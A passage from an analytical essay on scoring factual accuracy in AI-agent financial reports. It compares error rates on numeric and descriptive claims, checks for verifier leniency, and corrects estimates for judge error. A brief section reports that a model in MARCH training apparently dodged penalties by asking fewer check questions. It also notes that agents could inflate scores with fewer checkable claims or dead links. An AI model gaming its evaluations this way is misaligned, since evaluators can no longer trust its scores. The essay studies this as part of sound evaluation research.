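Some of the conflict remains even after this sorting. The models trained on *QuanTemp* scored only 62.9 even when given the fact-checkers' own explanations, so finding the evidence can't be the whole difficulty. Old models and the vague verdict "conflicting" account for some of this. But GPT-5.4 Pro, a recent model, still rejected more than a fifth of the true claims when Aarnes and Setty gave it the evidence and only two verdicts to choose from. Nobody has measured how often it would reject true descriptive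 claims from the same fact-checkers.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how accurately a current model checks numeric and descriptive claims from the same reports. Recent benchmarks usually divide their results by verdict. For instance, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* gives separate scores for claims that are supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, but not for claims that contain numbers. Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes both numeric and descriptive claims from research reports but gives only one accuracy score for each verifier.

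The data for comparing numeric and descriptive claims may already exist. Researchers with a labelled benchmark could sort its claims by kind and calculate how often a verifier accepts true and false claims of each kind. They would also need to separate claims that can be checked by looking up a source from those that require a calculation or a search, because the mix could decide the result. A sample full of revenue figures from annual reports would probably make verifiers look more reliable on numbers, while one full of market shares and world rankings might not.

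## Which kind do generated reports get wrong more often?

Numeric claims failed checks more often than descriptive ones in the most direct comparison available. Haque and colleagues checked company reports written by four AI research agents. In seven of eight comparisons, the cited sources supported a larger share of the descriptive claims than of the numeric ones. But an unsupported claim can still be true, and a verifier that accepts vague wording too easily would produce the same pattern.

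### How the benchmark works

Haque and colleagues randomly chose 25 technology, finance and health care companies from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They collected 100 reports by human analysts, one per company from each of two firms (Firm A and Firm B) for each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. The firms had published each report a few weeks before the company's results for that quarter.

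Four research agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. They came from OpenAI (running on the model o3), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), Grok (Grok 4) and Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning). All four date from 2025 and are well behind the agents of late 2026. To make the reports comparable, the researchers had o3 turn each firm's reports into a detailed template, which they put in the agents' instructions. The human reports were already out, so the instructions also limited the agents to sources from before the human reports' release, and nearly all the sources they cited met that limit.

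GPT-5 extracted the claims and citations from each report, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the text of the cited page. If a page's text wouldn't load, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source. The researchers labelled each claim as numeric or descriptive.

| | Numeric claims per report | Descriptive claims per report | Numeric claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
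| OpenAI, Firm A template | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini, Firm A template | 22.3 | 5.4 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok, Firm A template | 15.7 | 3.6 | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity, Firm A template | 20.6 | 4.3 | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| OpenAI, Firm B template | 25.4 | 3.1 | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| Gemini, Firm B template | 24.1 | 3.9 | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| Grok, Firm B template | 18.7 | 2.2 | 39.0% | 50.7% |
| Perplexity, Firm B template | 26.9 | 3.2 | 81.4% | 77.6% |

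The exception is Perplexity on the Firm B template, where numeric claims had a better support rate than descriptive ones. Even there, a typical report contained about five unsupported numeric claims and fewer than one unsupported descriptive claim, because it made eight times as many numeric claims. Across the eight rows, there were 5 to 14 times as many unsupported numeric claims as unsupported descriptive ones, so an editor correcting these reports would spend most of the time on numbers.

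### How much of the gap could be chance?

Each report has only two to five descriptive claims, so the rates for those claims are imprecise. How imprecise they are depends on the number of reports per agent, which Haque and colleagues don't state. Their design suggests 50 reports per template (25 companies and two quarters), but they refer to 100 AI reports in total, which would be 25 per agent. Nearly all their average quality grades for the Firm B template are multiples of 0.04, as they would be with 25 reports.

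If *p*₁ is the support rate for *n*₁ numeric claims and *p*₂ the rate for *n*₂ descriptive claims, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

For OpenAI's agent on the Firm A template, 25 reports would contain about 468 numeric and 120 descriptive claims. The margin is then 6.4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference of 4.5 points. The same calculation for every row gives:

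| | Descriptive rate minus numeric rate | Margin with 25 reports | Margin with 50 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Firm A template | +4.5 | ±6.4 | ±4.5 |
| Gemini, Firm A template | +6.6 | ±8.2 | ±5.8 |
| Grok, Firm A template | +11.7 | ±11.2 | ±7.9 |
| Perplexity, Firm A template | +15.0 | ±7.1 | ±5.0 |
| OpenAI, Firm B template | +7.1 | ±7.4 | ±5.2 |
| Gemini, Firm B template | +11.6 | ±10.7 | ±7.5 |
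| Grok, Firm B template | +11.7 | ±13.9 | ±9.9 |
| Perplexity, Firm B template | −3.8 | ±9.6 | ±6.8 |

Only three of the eight differences are larger than their margins of error with 25 reports, but six are with 50 reports. The true margins are probably wider, because claims in the same report often share a source and can all be wrong together.

The overall pattern is more certain than the result in any single row. The average difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points if there were 25 reports per agent and template. Doubling the variance to allow for shared sources would widen the margin to about 5 points, which is still smaller than the difference.

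Perplexity's reversal on the Firm B template could easily be due to chance. But the gap between its numeric and descriptive claims changed by almost 19 points from one template to the other, more than the margin of error of about 12 points for that change. The size of the gap may therefore depend on what the template requires as well as on the agent.

### Were the numbers wrong more often?

Some of the numbers were wrong, such as the date in the claim about the UK regulator's Amazon investigation. Newer agents make similar mistakes. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and software on real requests for financial research. One agent wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

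Haque and colleagues sorted the numeric claims that failed by subject:

| Subject | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements, such as revenue | 16% | 14% | 23% | 24% |
| Results by product, region or segment | 9% | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecasts and targets | 3% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| Growth rates | 3% | 7% | 18% | 10% |
| Dividends, share buybacks and splits | 9% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
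| ESG ratings | 31% | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| Profit margins and returns | 13% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Market value and valuation ratios | 13% | 9% | 2% | 4% |
| Share price and trading | 0% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Dates | 3% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| The wider economy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of failures that the percentages imply | 32 | 81 | 124 | 92 |

Figures from financial statements account for 67 of the 329 failures, the largest group, while dates account for only 8. But these are shares of the failures, not failure rates, so financial statements may have the most failures only because the reports quoted so many figures from them. The zeros for the wider economy could mean that the agents got those figures right or that they hardly used any.

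The table also can't show how many of the numbers were false, because a claim could fail simply by being absent from its cited page.

Better evidence that numbers are wrong more often comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, who built a system for checking answers about company filings. Three finance experts labelled the claims in 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two older OpenAI models. The share of claims that the evidence contradicted or couldn't settle varied widely by type:

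| Type of claim | Example | Contradicted or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated figure | A gross margin of 62.4% | 28.4% |
| Comparison | Revenue growth of 15% over the previous year | 22.1% |
| Stated value | Revenue of $42.3 billion | 19.7% |
| Reference to regulation | What a securities rule requires | 8.3% |

People assigned these labels, so the differences can't be explained by a language model judging leniently. The high rate for calculated figures makes sense because a model has to find several values and combine them correctly.

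The comparison with descriptive claims rests on little evidence. References to regulation made up only 5% of the sample, or about 250 claims. Guo and colleagues also had a category for attributes, such as who a company's finance chief is, which are closer to ordinary descriptive claims, but they don't publish that category's error rate. The models also wrote short answers to questions rather than reports, so they had fewer chances to describe strategy, risk or causes.

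### Was the verifier more lenient on descriptions?

Haque and colleagues can't rule this out because they report no human check of their claim verifier, either overall or by claim type. Eight finance experts graded the quality of some reports, and the team chose GPT-5 to judge quality because it agreed best with the experts. That test covered qualities such as coherence and depth of analysis, not whether a cited page supports a claim.

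A few mistakes by the verifier could produce this gap. Suppose OpenAI's agent made 120 descriptive claims on the Firm A template, and their true support rate was 84.9%, the same as for its numeric claims. About 18 of the 120 would lack support. If the verifier wrongly accepted five or six of those, the measured rate would rise to about the published 89.4%.

That is a false acceptance rate of about 30%. The same calculation for the other six rows where descriptive claims did better gives rates of 19% to 57%, assuming the verifier made no mistakes on numbers and rejected no supported descriptions.

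Rates like these are plausible because, in tests by Chen and colleagues, model judges usually kept the same verdict after a claim was reworded to be too strong. But some unsupported descriptions are more than subtle exaggerations, and a verifier should find it easier to catch those whose subject the page doesn't mention at all.

More searching may not solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-Researcher to verify claims and let it search more deeply, the cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28, but accuracy did not improve.

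#### Refuted claims in investment memos

A later study shows how a checking program can make descriptive claims look almost free of error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.8 Flash. They worked only from official documents that the researchers supplied, and the program checked the memos against the same documents.

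It extracted 77,272 claims and marked 1,063 of them, or 1.4%, as refuted:

| Reason for refutation | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 774 | 73% |
| Wrong growth calculation | 155 | 15% |
| False statement that the company had not disclosed a figure | 134 | 13% |

The table covers every refuted claim. The program refuted no claim for giving the wrong cause or misdescribing a risk, although the memos discussed causes and risks.

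The program's rules probably explain this better than the agents' skill does. The program refutes a claim only if it finds evidence that directly contradicts it for the same company, period and measure. This is practical for a revenue figure, but a company filing rarely contains the exact opposite of a sentence about causes or prospects. If the program finds related text instead, it can mark the claim as partially verified.

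For example, a memo on the retailer Home Depot reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, then states in the next sentence that "no listed driver declined year over year". The program marked the second claim as partially verified, although the sentence before it contradicts it.

The program applied a loose standard to some numbers too. The same memo gives quarterly sales of $52.8 billion for building materials alone, but $39.7 billion for the whole company. The larger figure is almost certainly for the full year, but the program also marked this claim as partially verified because one of its two figures matched.

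False statements about disclosure are the exception among descriptive claims, because the program can refute them by finding the missing figure, which is close to a lookup. For example, the agent's memo on Home Depot said growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", but the company's press release gives it as 0.8%. The agent running on GPT-5.5 made 132 of the 134 false statements of this kind, and those 132 were a third of its refuted claims. The prompt had told all the agents to say when information was not disclosed instead of guessing.

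An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found another weakness in the program's checks. Some memos described events from after the period the documents cover. No sentence in the documents contradicts such a claim, so the program may label it unverified even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it.

Human reviewers examined 200 claims labeled "refuted" and confirmed the label for 188, so it is fairly reliable. The number of false claims the program accepted is unknown, because the paper has blank placeholders where the results of its check on "verified" claims should be. Luo and colleagues sorted their claims into detailed types but published no totals for each type, so nobody can calculate separate error rates for numeric and descriptive claims from their paper.

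#### Too strict on numbers?

A verifier can also create a gap by rejecting correct numbers. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to detect unsupported claims. Its F1 score was 95.6 for attributes and 88.1 for stated values, the lowest of their six types.

Figures that a company had later revised, where the filings contained both the old and the new value, caused 31% of the model's false alarms. Hedged wording caused 52%, so the model was strict about more than numbers. It also missed many small numeric errors, catching only 71% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one.

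### Did the citations suit descriptions better?

Two of the claims that failed in Haque and colleagues' benchmark were true. One report valued the software company Synopsys's acquisition of its rival Ansys at about $35 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, but the report's link leads to an error page. The researchers found no copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. The archive doesn't hold every page, but the address, which is just the site's name and a few obvious words, also looks like a guess.

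The other report stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding. That is also true, but the report cited an article on Amazon's quarterly earnings that doesn't mention the number of shares.

Checking claims against their citations could favour descriptive claims, as the share count suggests. Almost any article on Amazon's earnings would support the general claim that the company runs a large cloud business, but few would give the number of shares. If an agent cites pages that are only roughly relevant, its numbers will fail the check more often than its descriptions, even if both are equally accurate.

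Cited pages can also change. A page that displays a company's current market value, share price or ESG rating may show a different figure by the time a verifier opens it. These subjects account for 14 of the 32 numeric failures by OpenAI's agent and 28 of the 81 by Gemini, but only 15 of the 216 by the other two agents. Some of those figures may have been wrong to begin with, but page changes could explain part of the gap for OpenAI and Gemini.

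Invented links are a weaker explanation for the difference between the two kinds. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 13.3% of the links from Gemini's research agent were invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. This fits Gemini's lower support rates in the benchmark, where 43.3% of its claims on the Firm B template had citations that the verifier couldn't use. But an invented link makes either kind of claim fail, so invented links could widen the gap only if agents produced them more often for numeric claims, which neither study measured.

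A better test would judge separately whether a claim has a source and whether it is true, as Zhou and colleagues do. Their verifier first looks for support in the agent's record of its research, then checks the facts against outside evidence where necessary. On samples of claims, both kinds of verdict matched those of finance experts about 92% of the time.

Many claims without support in the record were true. Labeling every unsupported claim a hallucination would have been wrong in 43% to 91% of cases, depending on the agent. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included a hallucinated claim in only 0.9% of its answers, but 14.8% of its claims were true but had no support in its record.

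Zhou and colleagues compare claims with the agent's research record rather than with its citations, so their rates don't apply directly to the earlier benchmark. They also break down their results by task instead of by claim type. Answers to comparison questions contained a hallucinated claim most often (22.5%), but such answers can include both numeric and descriptive claims. Even so, given their results, many of the unsupported numbers in the 2025 reports were probably true.

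The three explanations could all be true. Guo and colleagues' expert labels suggest a real difference in accuracy, at least for calculated figures, but they come from short answers. A lenient verifier or poorly chosen citations could explain the benchmark's own results equally well.

### The human analysts' reports

Haque and colleagues also checked the reports written by human analysts, but with a different method, because analysts often don't cite their sources. The researchers pasted the reports into ChatGPT, where GPT-5.2 extracted the claims and searched the web for evidence on each one.

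For Firm A, the model found support for 75.9% of the claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors. The published rates for Firm B are 51.1%, 2.3% and 2.3%. These add up to only 56%, so at least one must be a misprint.

These figures don't show that OpenAI's agent, with an overall support rate of 86.0% on the same template, was more accurate than Firm A's analysts, because the two rates measure different things. The agent chose a page for each claim, and the claim counted as supported if the page contained it. The analysts' claims counted as supported only if a model could find public evidence for them, but analysts also use private sources such as proprietary data.

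What counts as an error also differs. A claim in a human report was an error only if the evidence conflicted with it, not if a cited page merely lacked it. The claims about Ansys and Amazon's shares would probably have passed that test, because a web search finds evidence for both.

Even the 4.7% error rate for Firm A probably includes some false alarms over rounding. The two errors that Haque and colleagues describe, about Momenta and CVS, are both numeric. But the paper doesn't break down the human results by claim type, so it can't show whether analysts also get numbers wrong more often than descriptions.

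Running the same open search on the AI reports would help explain the gap. If most of the unsupported numbers were true, the agents' main problem would be their citations. Experts would also need to review a sample of the descriptive claims that the verifier accepted, because a search by another lenient model could repeat the same mistakes.

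## How should an accuracy score combine the two kinds?

The simplest score is the support rate of all the claims together. This pooled score depends on the mix of claims as well as on their quality. Suppose 90% of an agent's numeric claims and 50% of its descriptive claims are supported. A report with 20 of each has 28 supported claims out of 40, a score of 70%. If the agent adds 60 numeric claims, the score rises to 82%, even though the support rate for each kind stays the same.

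If *w* is the numeric share of the claims, and *n* and *d* are the support rates for numeric and descriptive claims, then

pooled score = *wn* + (1 − *w*)*d*

A better agent can therefore get a lower score:

| Report | Numeric claims supported | Descriptive claims supported | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70% |
| Same agent, more numbers | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% |
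| Better agent, even mix | 46 of 50 (92%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 76% |

The agent in the last row is more accurate on both kinds of claim but scores six points lower than the report full of numbers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In the company reports that Haque and colleagues studied, 80% to 92% of the claims were numeric, so the overall score mostly measures numeric accuracy. OpenAI's agent, for example, scored 83.0% overall on the Firm B template and 82.5% on numeric claims alone. If every one of its descriptive claims had failed, it would still have scored about 74% overall. This imbalance barely distorts the ranking of the four agents, because they all wrote similar proportions of numeric claims when they followed the same template. The bigger problem is that an agent could get much worse at describing companies with little change in its overall score.

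One remedy is to average the two support rates, which gives both reports by the first agent 70% and the better agent 76%. But in a report with only three descriptive claims, one more failure among them would lower the average by 17 points, so it is safer to pool each kind of claim across many reports before averaging. Evaluators can also apply a fixed mix, such as 80% numeric and 20% descriptive, to every agent. Either method gives a fair ranking, but readers also need both rates, because an average of 70% could come from rates of 90% and 50% or from two rates of 70%.

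Combining long and short reports raises a similar problem. If one report has 5 supported claims out of 5 and another has 50 out of 100, pooling the claims gives 52%, while averaging the two reports' scores gives 75%. *LLMpedia* averages over articles, and *DeepResearchEval* in effect pools the claims. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't comparable.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

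Even separate rates for numeric and descriptive claims can mislead if the verifier is more lenient with one kind. Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the verifier accepts supported and unsupported claims of each kind.

Let *t* be the true support rate, *a* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. The verifier accepts a share *a* of the supported claims and a share *f* of the rest, so the observed support rate is

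*p* = *at* + *f*(1 − *t*) = *f* + (*a* − *f*)*t*

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *a* − *f* gives

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

or, in words,

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Here is an invented example in which both kinds of claim are equally good but the verifier is more lenient with descriptions:

| | Numeric | Descriptive |
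|---|---|---|
| True support rate | 80% | 80% |
| True acceptance rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Supported claims accepted, per 100 claims | 76 | 76 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, per 100 claims | 2 | 8 |
| Observed support rate | 78% | 84% |
| Corrected rate | (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 80% | (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 80% |

The verifier alone creates a gap of six points. Haque and colleagues published no acceptance rates for their verifier, so nobody can correct their results this way.

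The formula comes from epidemiology, where it corrects estimates of how many people have a disease when the test is imperfect. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Lee and colleagues also show why the observed rate can be too high or too low. A verifier's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when the true rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *a*). The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. In the invented example, the point is 67% for numbers and 89% for descriptions. The true rate of 80% lies between them, so the observed rate is too low for numbers and too high for descriptions.

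### What the correction costs

A corrected rate is less precise than the observed rate. Dividing by *a* − *f* magnifies any random error, and the acceptance rates are themselves estimates from a sample of claims that people have labelled. If the verifier checks *n* claims, and the labelled sample has *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported claims, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an approximate 95% margin of error of

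1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ) / (*a* − *f*)

Suppose the verifier in the example checks 1,000 claims of each kind. People also label a separate random sample of 200 claims of each kind from the same reports, and find 160 supported and 40 unsupported. The margins, in percentage points, are then:

| Estimate | Numeric | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
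| Observed rate, without correction | 78% ± 2.6 | 84% ± 2.3 |
| Corrected rate, if the acceptance rates were known exactly | 80% ± 3.0 | 80% ± 4.1 |
| Corrected rate, with acceptance rates from the labelled sample | 80% ± 4.9 | 80% ± 8.5 |
| Labelled sample alone, ignoring the verifier | 80% ± 5.5 | 80% ± 5.5 |
| Labelled sample, adjusted using the verifier | 80% ± 3.7 | 80% ± 4.6 |

The uncorrected rate for descriptions has the smallest margin in the table, but the true value of 80% lies outside it. The corrected rate's margin includes the true value but is wider than the margin from the 200 human labels alone, so in this case the evaluators would have done better to ignore the verifier's 1,000 verdicts.

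The last row shows PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the verifier to adjust the estimate. If the verifier accepted 87% of the labelled sample but only 84% of the full set, the sample probably contained slightly too many good claims, so PPI++ lowers the estimate from the human labels a little. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ performed much better than the formula when the verifier was poor. But it needs fresh labels for each system under test, while the formula can reuse acceptance rates from earlier work if they still apply.

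The formula can fail completely when the labelled sample is small. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that it often gives negative rates. For example, if a verifier accepts 35% of a report's descriptive claims and its estimated false acceptance rate is 40%, the corrected support rate is −9%.

This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study therefore kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

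*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a range of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points for the corrected difference between two experimental conditions, with 48 labelled examples for each condition. The range is too wide to show which condition did better, but reporting it is more honest than giving a precise figure that ignores the scorer's mistakes.

### Why each kind needs its own correction

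Measuring the verifier's mistakes once, on a mixture of claims, saves labelling, but applying the same correction to both kinds can make the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In the invented example, an even mixture would give a false acceptance rate of 0.25. Applying this to both kinds gives corrected rates of 76% for numbers and 84% for descriptions. The true gap is zero, but the correction widens the measured gap from six points to almost nine.

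Fiedler found the same problem when comparing language models. One judge graded two small models' answers to biology questions. The difference between its true and false acceptance rates was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler reports a case in biology where a shared correction ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

Work outside language models already uses separate corrections. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on detecting machine faults from vibration, groups recordings by difficulty and corrects each group separately. It assumes that, among recordings without faults, reviewers raise false alarms on 5% to 10% of the clear ones and 15% to 30% of the hard ones.

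The numeric and descriptive groups may each be too broad. A verifier can be strict about revenue figures and lenient about calculated growth rates, or good at catching outdated statuses and poor at catching dropped hedges. But each new group needs its own labelled sample, so it makes sense to split a group only where the verifier's mistakes differ a lot within it.

### Claims that nobody could settle

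So far, "unsupported" has included both contradicted claims and claims that the evidence couldn't settle. Combining them can hide large differences between agents. On the Firm B template, Gemini's and Grok's agents seem almost equally unreliable in Haque and colleagues' results, with 45.0% and 40.6% of their claims supported:

| Agent, Firm B template | Supported | Not found in the citation | Citation unusable | Supported, of claims with a usable citation |
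|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% | 79% |
| Grok | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% | 47% |

A citation is unusable if its link is too general, leads to a page that keeps changing, or doesn't open. Among claims with usable citations, the verifier found support for about 79% of Gemini's but only 47% of Grok's. Gemini's agent mostly needs working links to specific pages, while Grok's needs sources that support what it writes.

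The extra column also shows why Gemini did much worse on the Firm B template than on the Firm A template, where it scored 69.6%. Almost the entire drop came from unusable citations, which rose from 13.1% to 43.3%. Its support rate for claims with usable citations was nearly the same, at 80% on Firm A and 79% on Firm B.

The rate for settled claims shouldn't replace the overall rate, though. An agent could raise it by attaching dead links to doubtful claims, and more than four in ten claims in Gemini's reports would still be impossible for a reader to check. The settled claims may also be easier than the rest. Gemini's true rate would be 45% if none of its unsettled claims had support and 88% if all of them did. Grok's would be between 41% and 54%. If at least 22% of Gemini's unsettled claims had support, its true rate would be higher than Grok's even if all of Grok's unsettled claims had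 support.

#### When the evidence runs out

A September 2026 presentation of *LLMpedia* shows what happens as a model writes about more obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about subjects linked from that article, then about subjects linked from those, and so on. The checker compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia:

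| Links from the first article | Subjects that Wikipedia covers | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 57% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The support rate falls by 38 points between one link and six, while the contradicted share never exceeds 2%. Saeed and Razniewski, who built LLMpedia, write at one point that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The table can't establish this, because a false statement about an obscure subject is also less likely to have evidence against it. Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that the unverifiable claims could be obscure knowledge or plausible inventions, and that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish the two. At six links, anywhere from 56% to 99% of the claims could be correct,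 even if the verifier made no mistakes.

The choice of evidence can change the score as much as the quality of the writing does. For the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society, the checker found support in Wikipedia for four of ten claims and couldn't settle the other six. When it used a selection of other websites, it found support for five of those six, which raised the support rate from 40% to 90%.

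*DeepResearchEval* also found that research agents made more unverifiable statements than wrong ones. Across nine systems from 2025, the checker marked 4% to 15% of statements as wrong and 14% to 29% as unknown. The paper's main score counts both against the system. On that score, Claude and Perplexity are almost tied, at 60.7% and 58.9%. But 14.8% of Perplexity's statements were wrong, compared with 10.8% of Claude's, and that difference matters more to a reader who might act on the statements.

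Records seldom contradict a vague description outright, so many of the unsettled claims may be descriptive. If they are, leaving them out would also give numeric claims an even larger share of a combined score than they have in the report.

### Should serious errors count for more?

Haque and colleagues give every claim the same weight in their support rate. A wrong founding year therefore lowers the rate as much as a false statement that a company complies with its loan conditions, although a bank could demand its money back over the false compliance statement.

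Their benchmark does weight errors by size in another measure. For recommendations to buy or sell shares, it reports how often the agent predicted the direction of the price correctly, and also a loss based on how far the share moved relative to the market. A "buy" on a share that falls 20 points behind the market adds ten times as much to the loss as one on a share that falls two points behind. Over three months, Gemini's agent got the direction right 72.7% of the time and Firm A's analysts 64.5%, yet the analysts had a slightly lower average loss (0.036 compared with 0.037). This may be partly because some "hold" recommendations also add to the loss, while the direction measure excludes them.

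The same idea can apply to claims. If claim *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *vᵢ* is 1 when the claim is supported and 0 otherwise, the weighted score is

Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Suppose a report on Harlow Tools, the invented company, makes nine correct minor claims and one false claim about the company's loan. With equal weights, the report scores 90%. If the loan claim counts ten times as much as each other claim, the score is 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. If it counts five times as much, the score is 64%. An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the verdicts could get almost any score.

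An evaluator could set weights in advance. DeepResearchEval gives checked facts equal weight, but for its separate measure of writing quality, it has a language model weight qualities such as coverage and clarity for each task and justify every weight. A model could weight facts in the same way, but people would need to test whether its weights matched their own judgments of which errors are serious.

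A claim's weight should depend on its consequences, not on whether it is numeric or descriptive. A drug dose (numeric) matters more than an office address (descriptive), but "the company is solvent" (descriptive) matters far more than the year of the company's logo (numeric). It is simpler than weighting to mark the high-consequence claims before checking, have people check all of them, and list the failures separately. Readers can then see that the loan claim is false, which they couldn't tell from a score of 47%.

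At the extreme, one serious error can fail the whole report. This may be sensible for a drug label, but it makes a poor general score because longer reports are more likely to fail.

### Verifiers that mostly check numbers

A score may also favour numbers because the checker examines little else. *DeepResearchEval* instructs its checker to focus on key statements, "especially those involving numbers, news, events, dates, locations, or people", and not to verify every sentence. This saves effort, and the checker does examine claims without citations, which many systems skip. But the score may leave out a claim that a merger caused a fall in sales, or that a risk is small.

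The human test of the checker covered only statements that the checker had examined, so it gives no information about the ones it left out. Four experts labelled 80 statements and agreed with the checker on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same verdict. An expert helped by a language model then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and found the checker right in 70% of them. The overall agreement rate is also not enough for the correction formula, which needs separate rates for supported and unsupported claims.

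Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, go further and check only numbers. MARCH is a method for training a language model to stay faithful to documents. The model plays three roles:

1. It answers a question using the documents.
2. It finds every "critical number" in the answer and writes a question to which that number is the exact answer.
3. It answers those questions from the documents, without seeing its original answer.

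The model receives a reward of 0 if all the numbers match and −1 if any differ. Li and colleagues chose numbers because models often misquote them and a program can compare them exactly.

One of their examples is an answer about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. It includes the claims that patients don't respond to levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, and that the condition is associated with eating more soursop, a tropical fruit. The model generates questions only about five percentages, not about either of these claims, so it could have written that soursop causes the disease without losing any reward.

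Even the numeric check is incomplete in this example. The answer gives the share of patients with hallucinations as 52% to 59%. The model confirms both numbers, but its notes show that 52% refers to one group of patients and 59% to another. The answer presents these separate results as a range for the whole condition.

Training on numbers still seems to have improved the answers more generally. A larger model judged whole answers on two sets of tests, and the average share it considered faithful rose from 55% to 75%. That is good evidence for MARCH as a training method, but it doesn't make the share of matching numbers a good score for a report, because a report could match every number and still get causes, risks and statuses wrong.

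The number of questions also fell during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have been avoiding penalties by asking about fewer claims, and they largely stopped the decline by requiring a minimum number of questions, such as three. An agent judged by its support rate could likewise avoid penalties by writing fewer checkable statements. In DeepResearchEval, DeepSeek's and Gemini's agents scored 76.4% and 76.6%, but DeepSeek's reports averaged 25 checked statements and Gemini's averaged 87. A score should therefore be reported with the number of claims of each kind and the number that the checker left out.

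### A worked score report

Suppose an agent writes a set of reports on toolmakers. The reports contain 1,000 claims, 800 numeric and 200 descriptive, and a verifier checks all of them. People then check a sample without seeing the verifier's verdicts.

The human-checked sample in *LLMpedia* is a useful example because it has equal numbers of claims with each verdict. A simple random sample of the same size would have included only one or two contradicted claims. But the verifier's mistakes nearly cancelled out in the balanced sample, and they might not in the full encyclopedia, where about 1% of claims are contradicted instead of a third. Evaluators therefore have to weight the results by how common each verdict is.

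For the toolmaker reports, people check 50 claims for each verdict and kind, or all of them if there are fewer than 50. All the figures are invented:

| Verifier's verdict | Numeric claims | Supported, according to people | Descriptive claims | Supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 608 | 48 of 50 | 160 | 41 of 50 |
| Contradicted | 112 | 8 of 50 | 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unverifiable | 80 | 10 of 50 | 34 | 6 of 34 |

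The estimated number of supported numeric claims is 608 × 48/50 + 112 × 8/50 + 80 × 10/50, or about 618 of 800. The same calculation gives about 138 of the 200 descriptive claims. People also sort the remaining claims in the sample into contradicted and unverifiable, and the evaluators weight those results in the same way. The published report could look like this:

| | Numeric | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
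| Claims checked by the verifier | 800 | 200 |
| Claims left out | 0 | 0 |
| Observed support rate | 76% | 80% |
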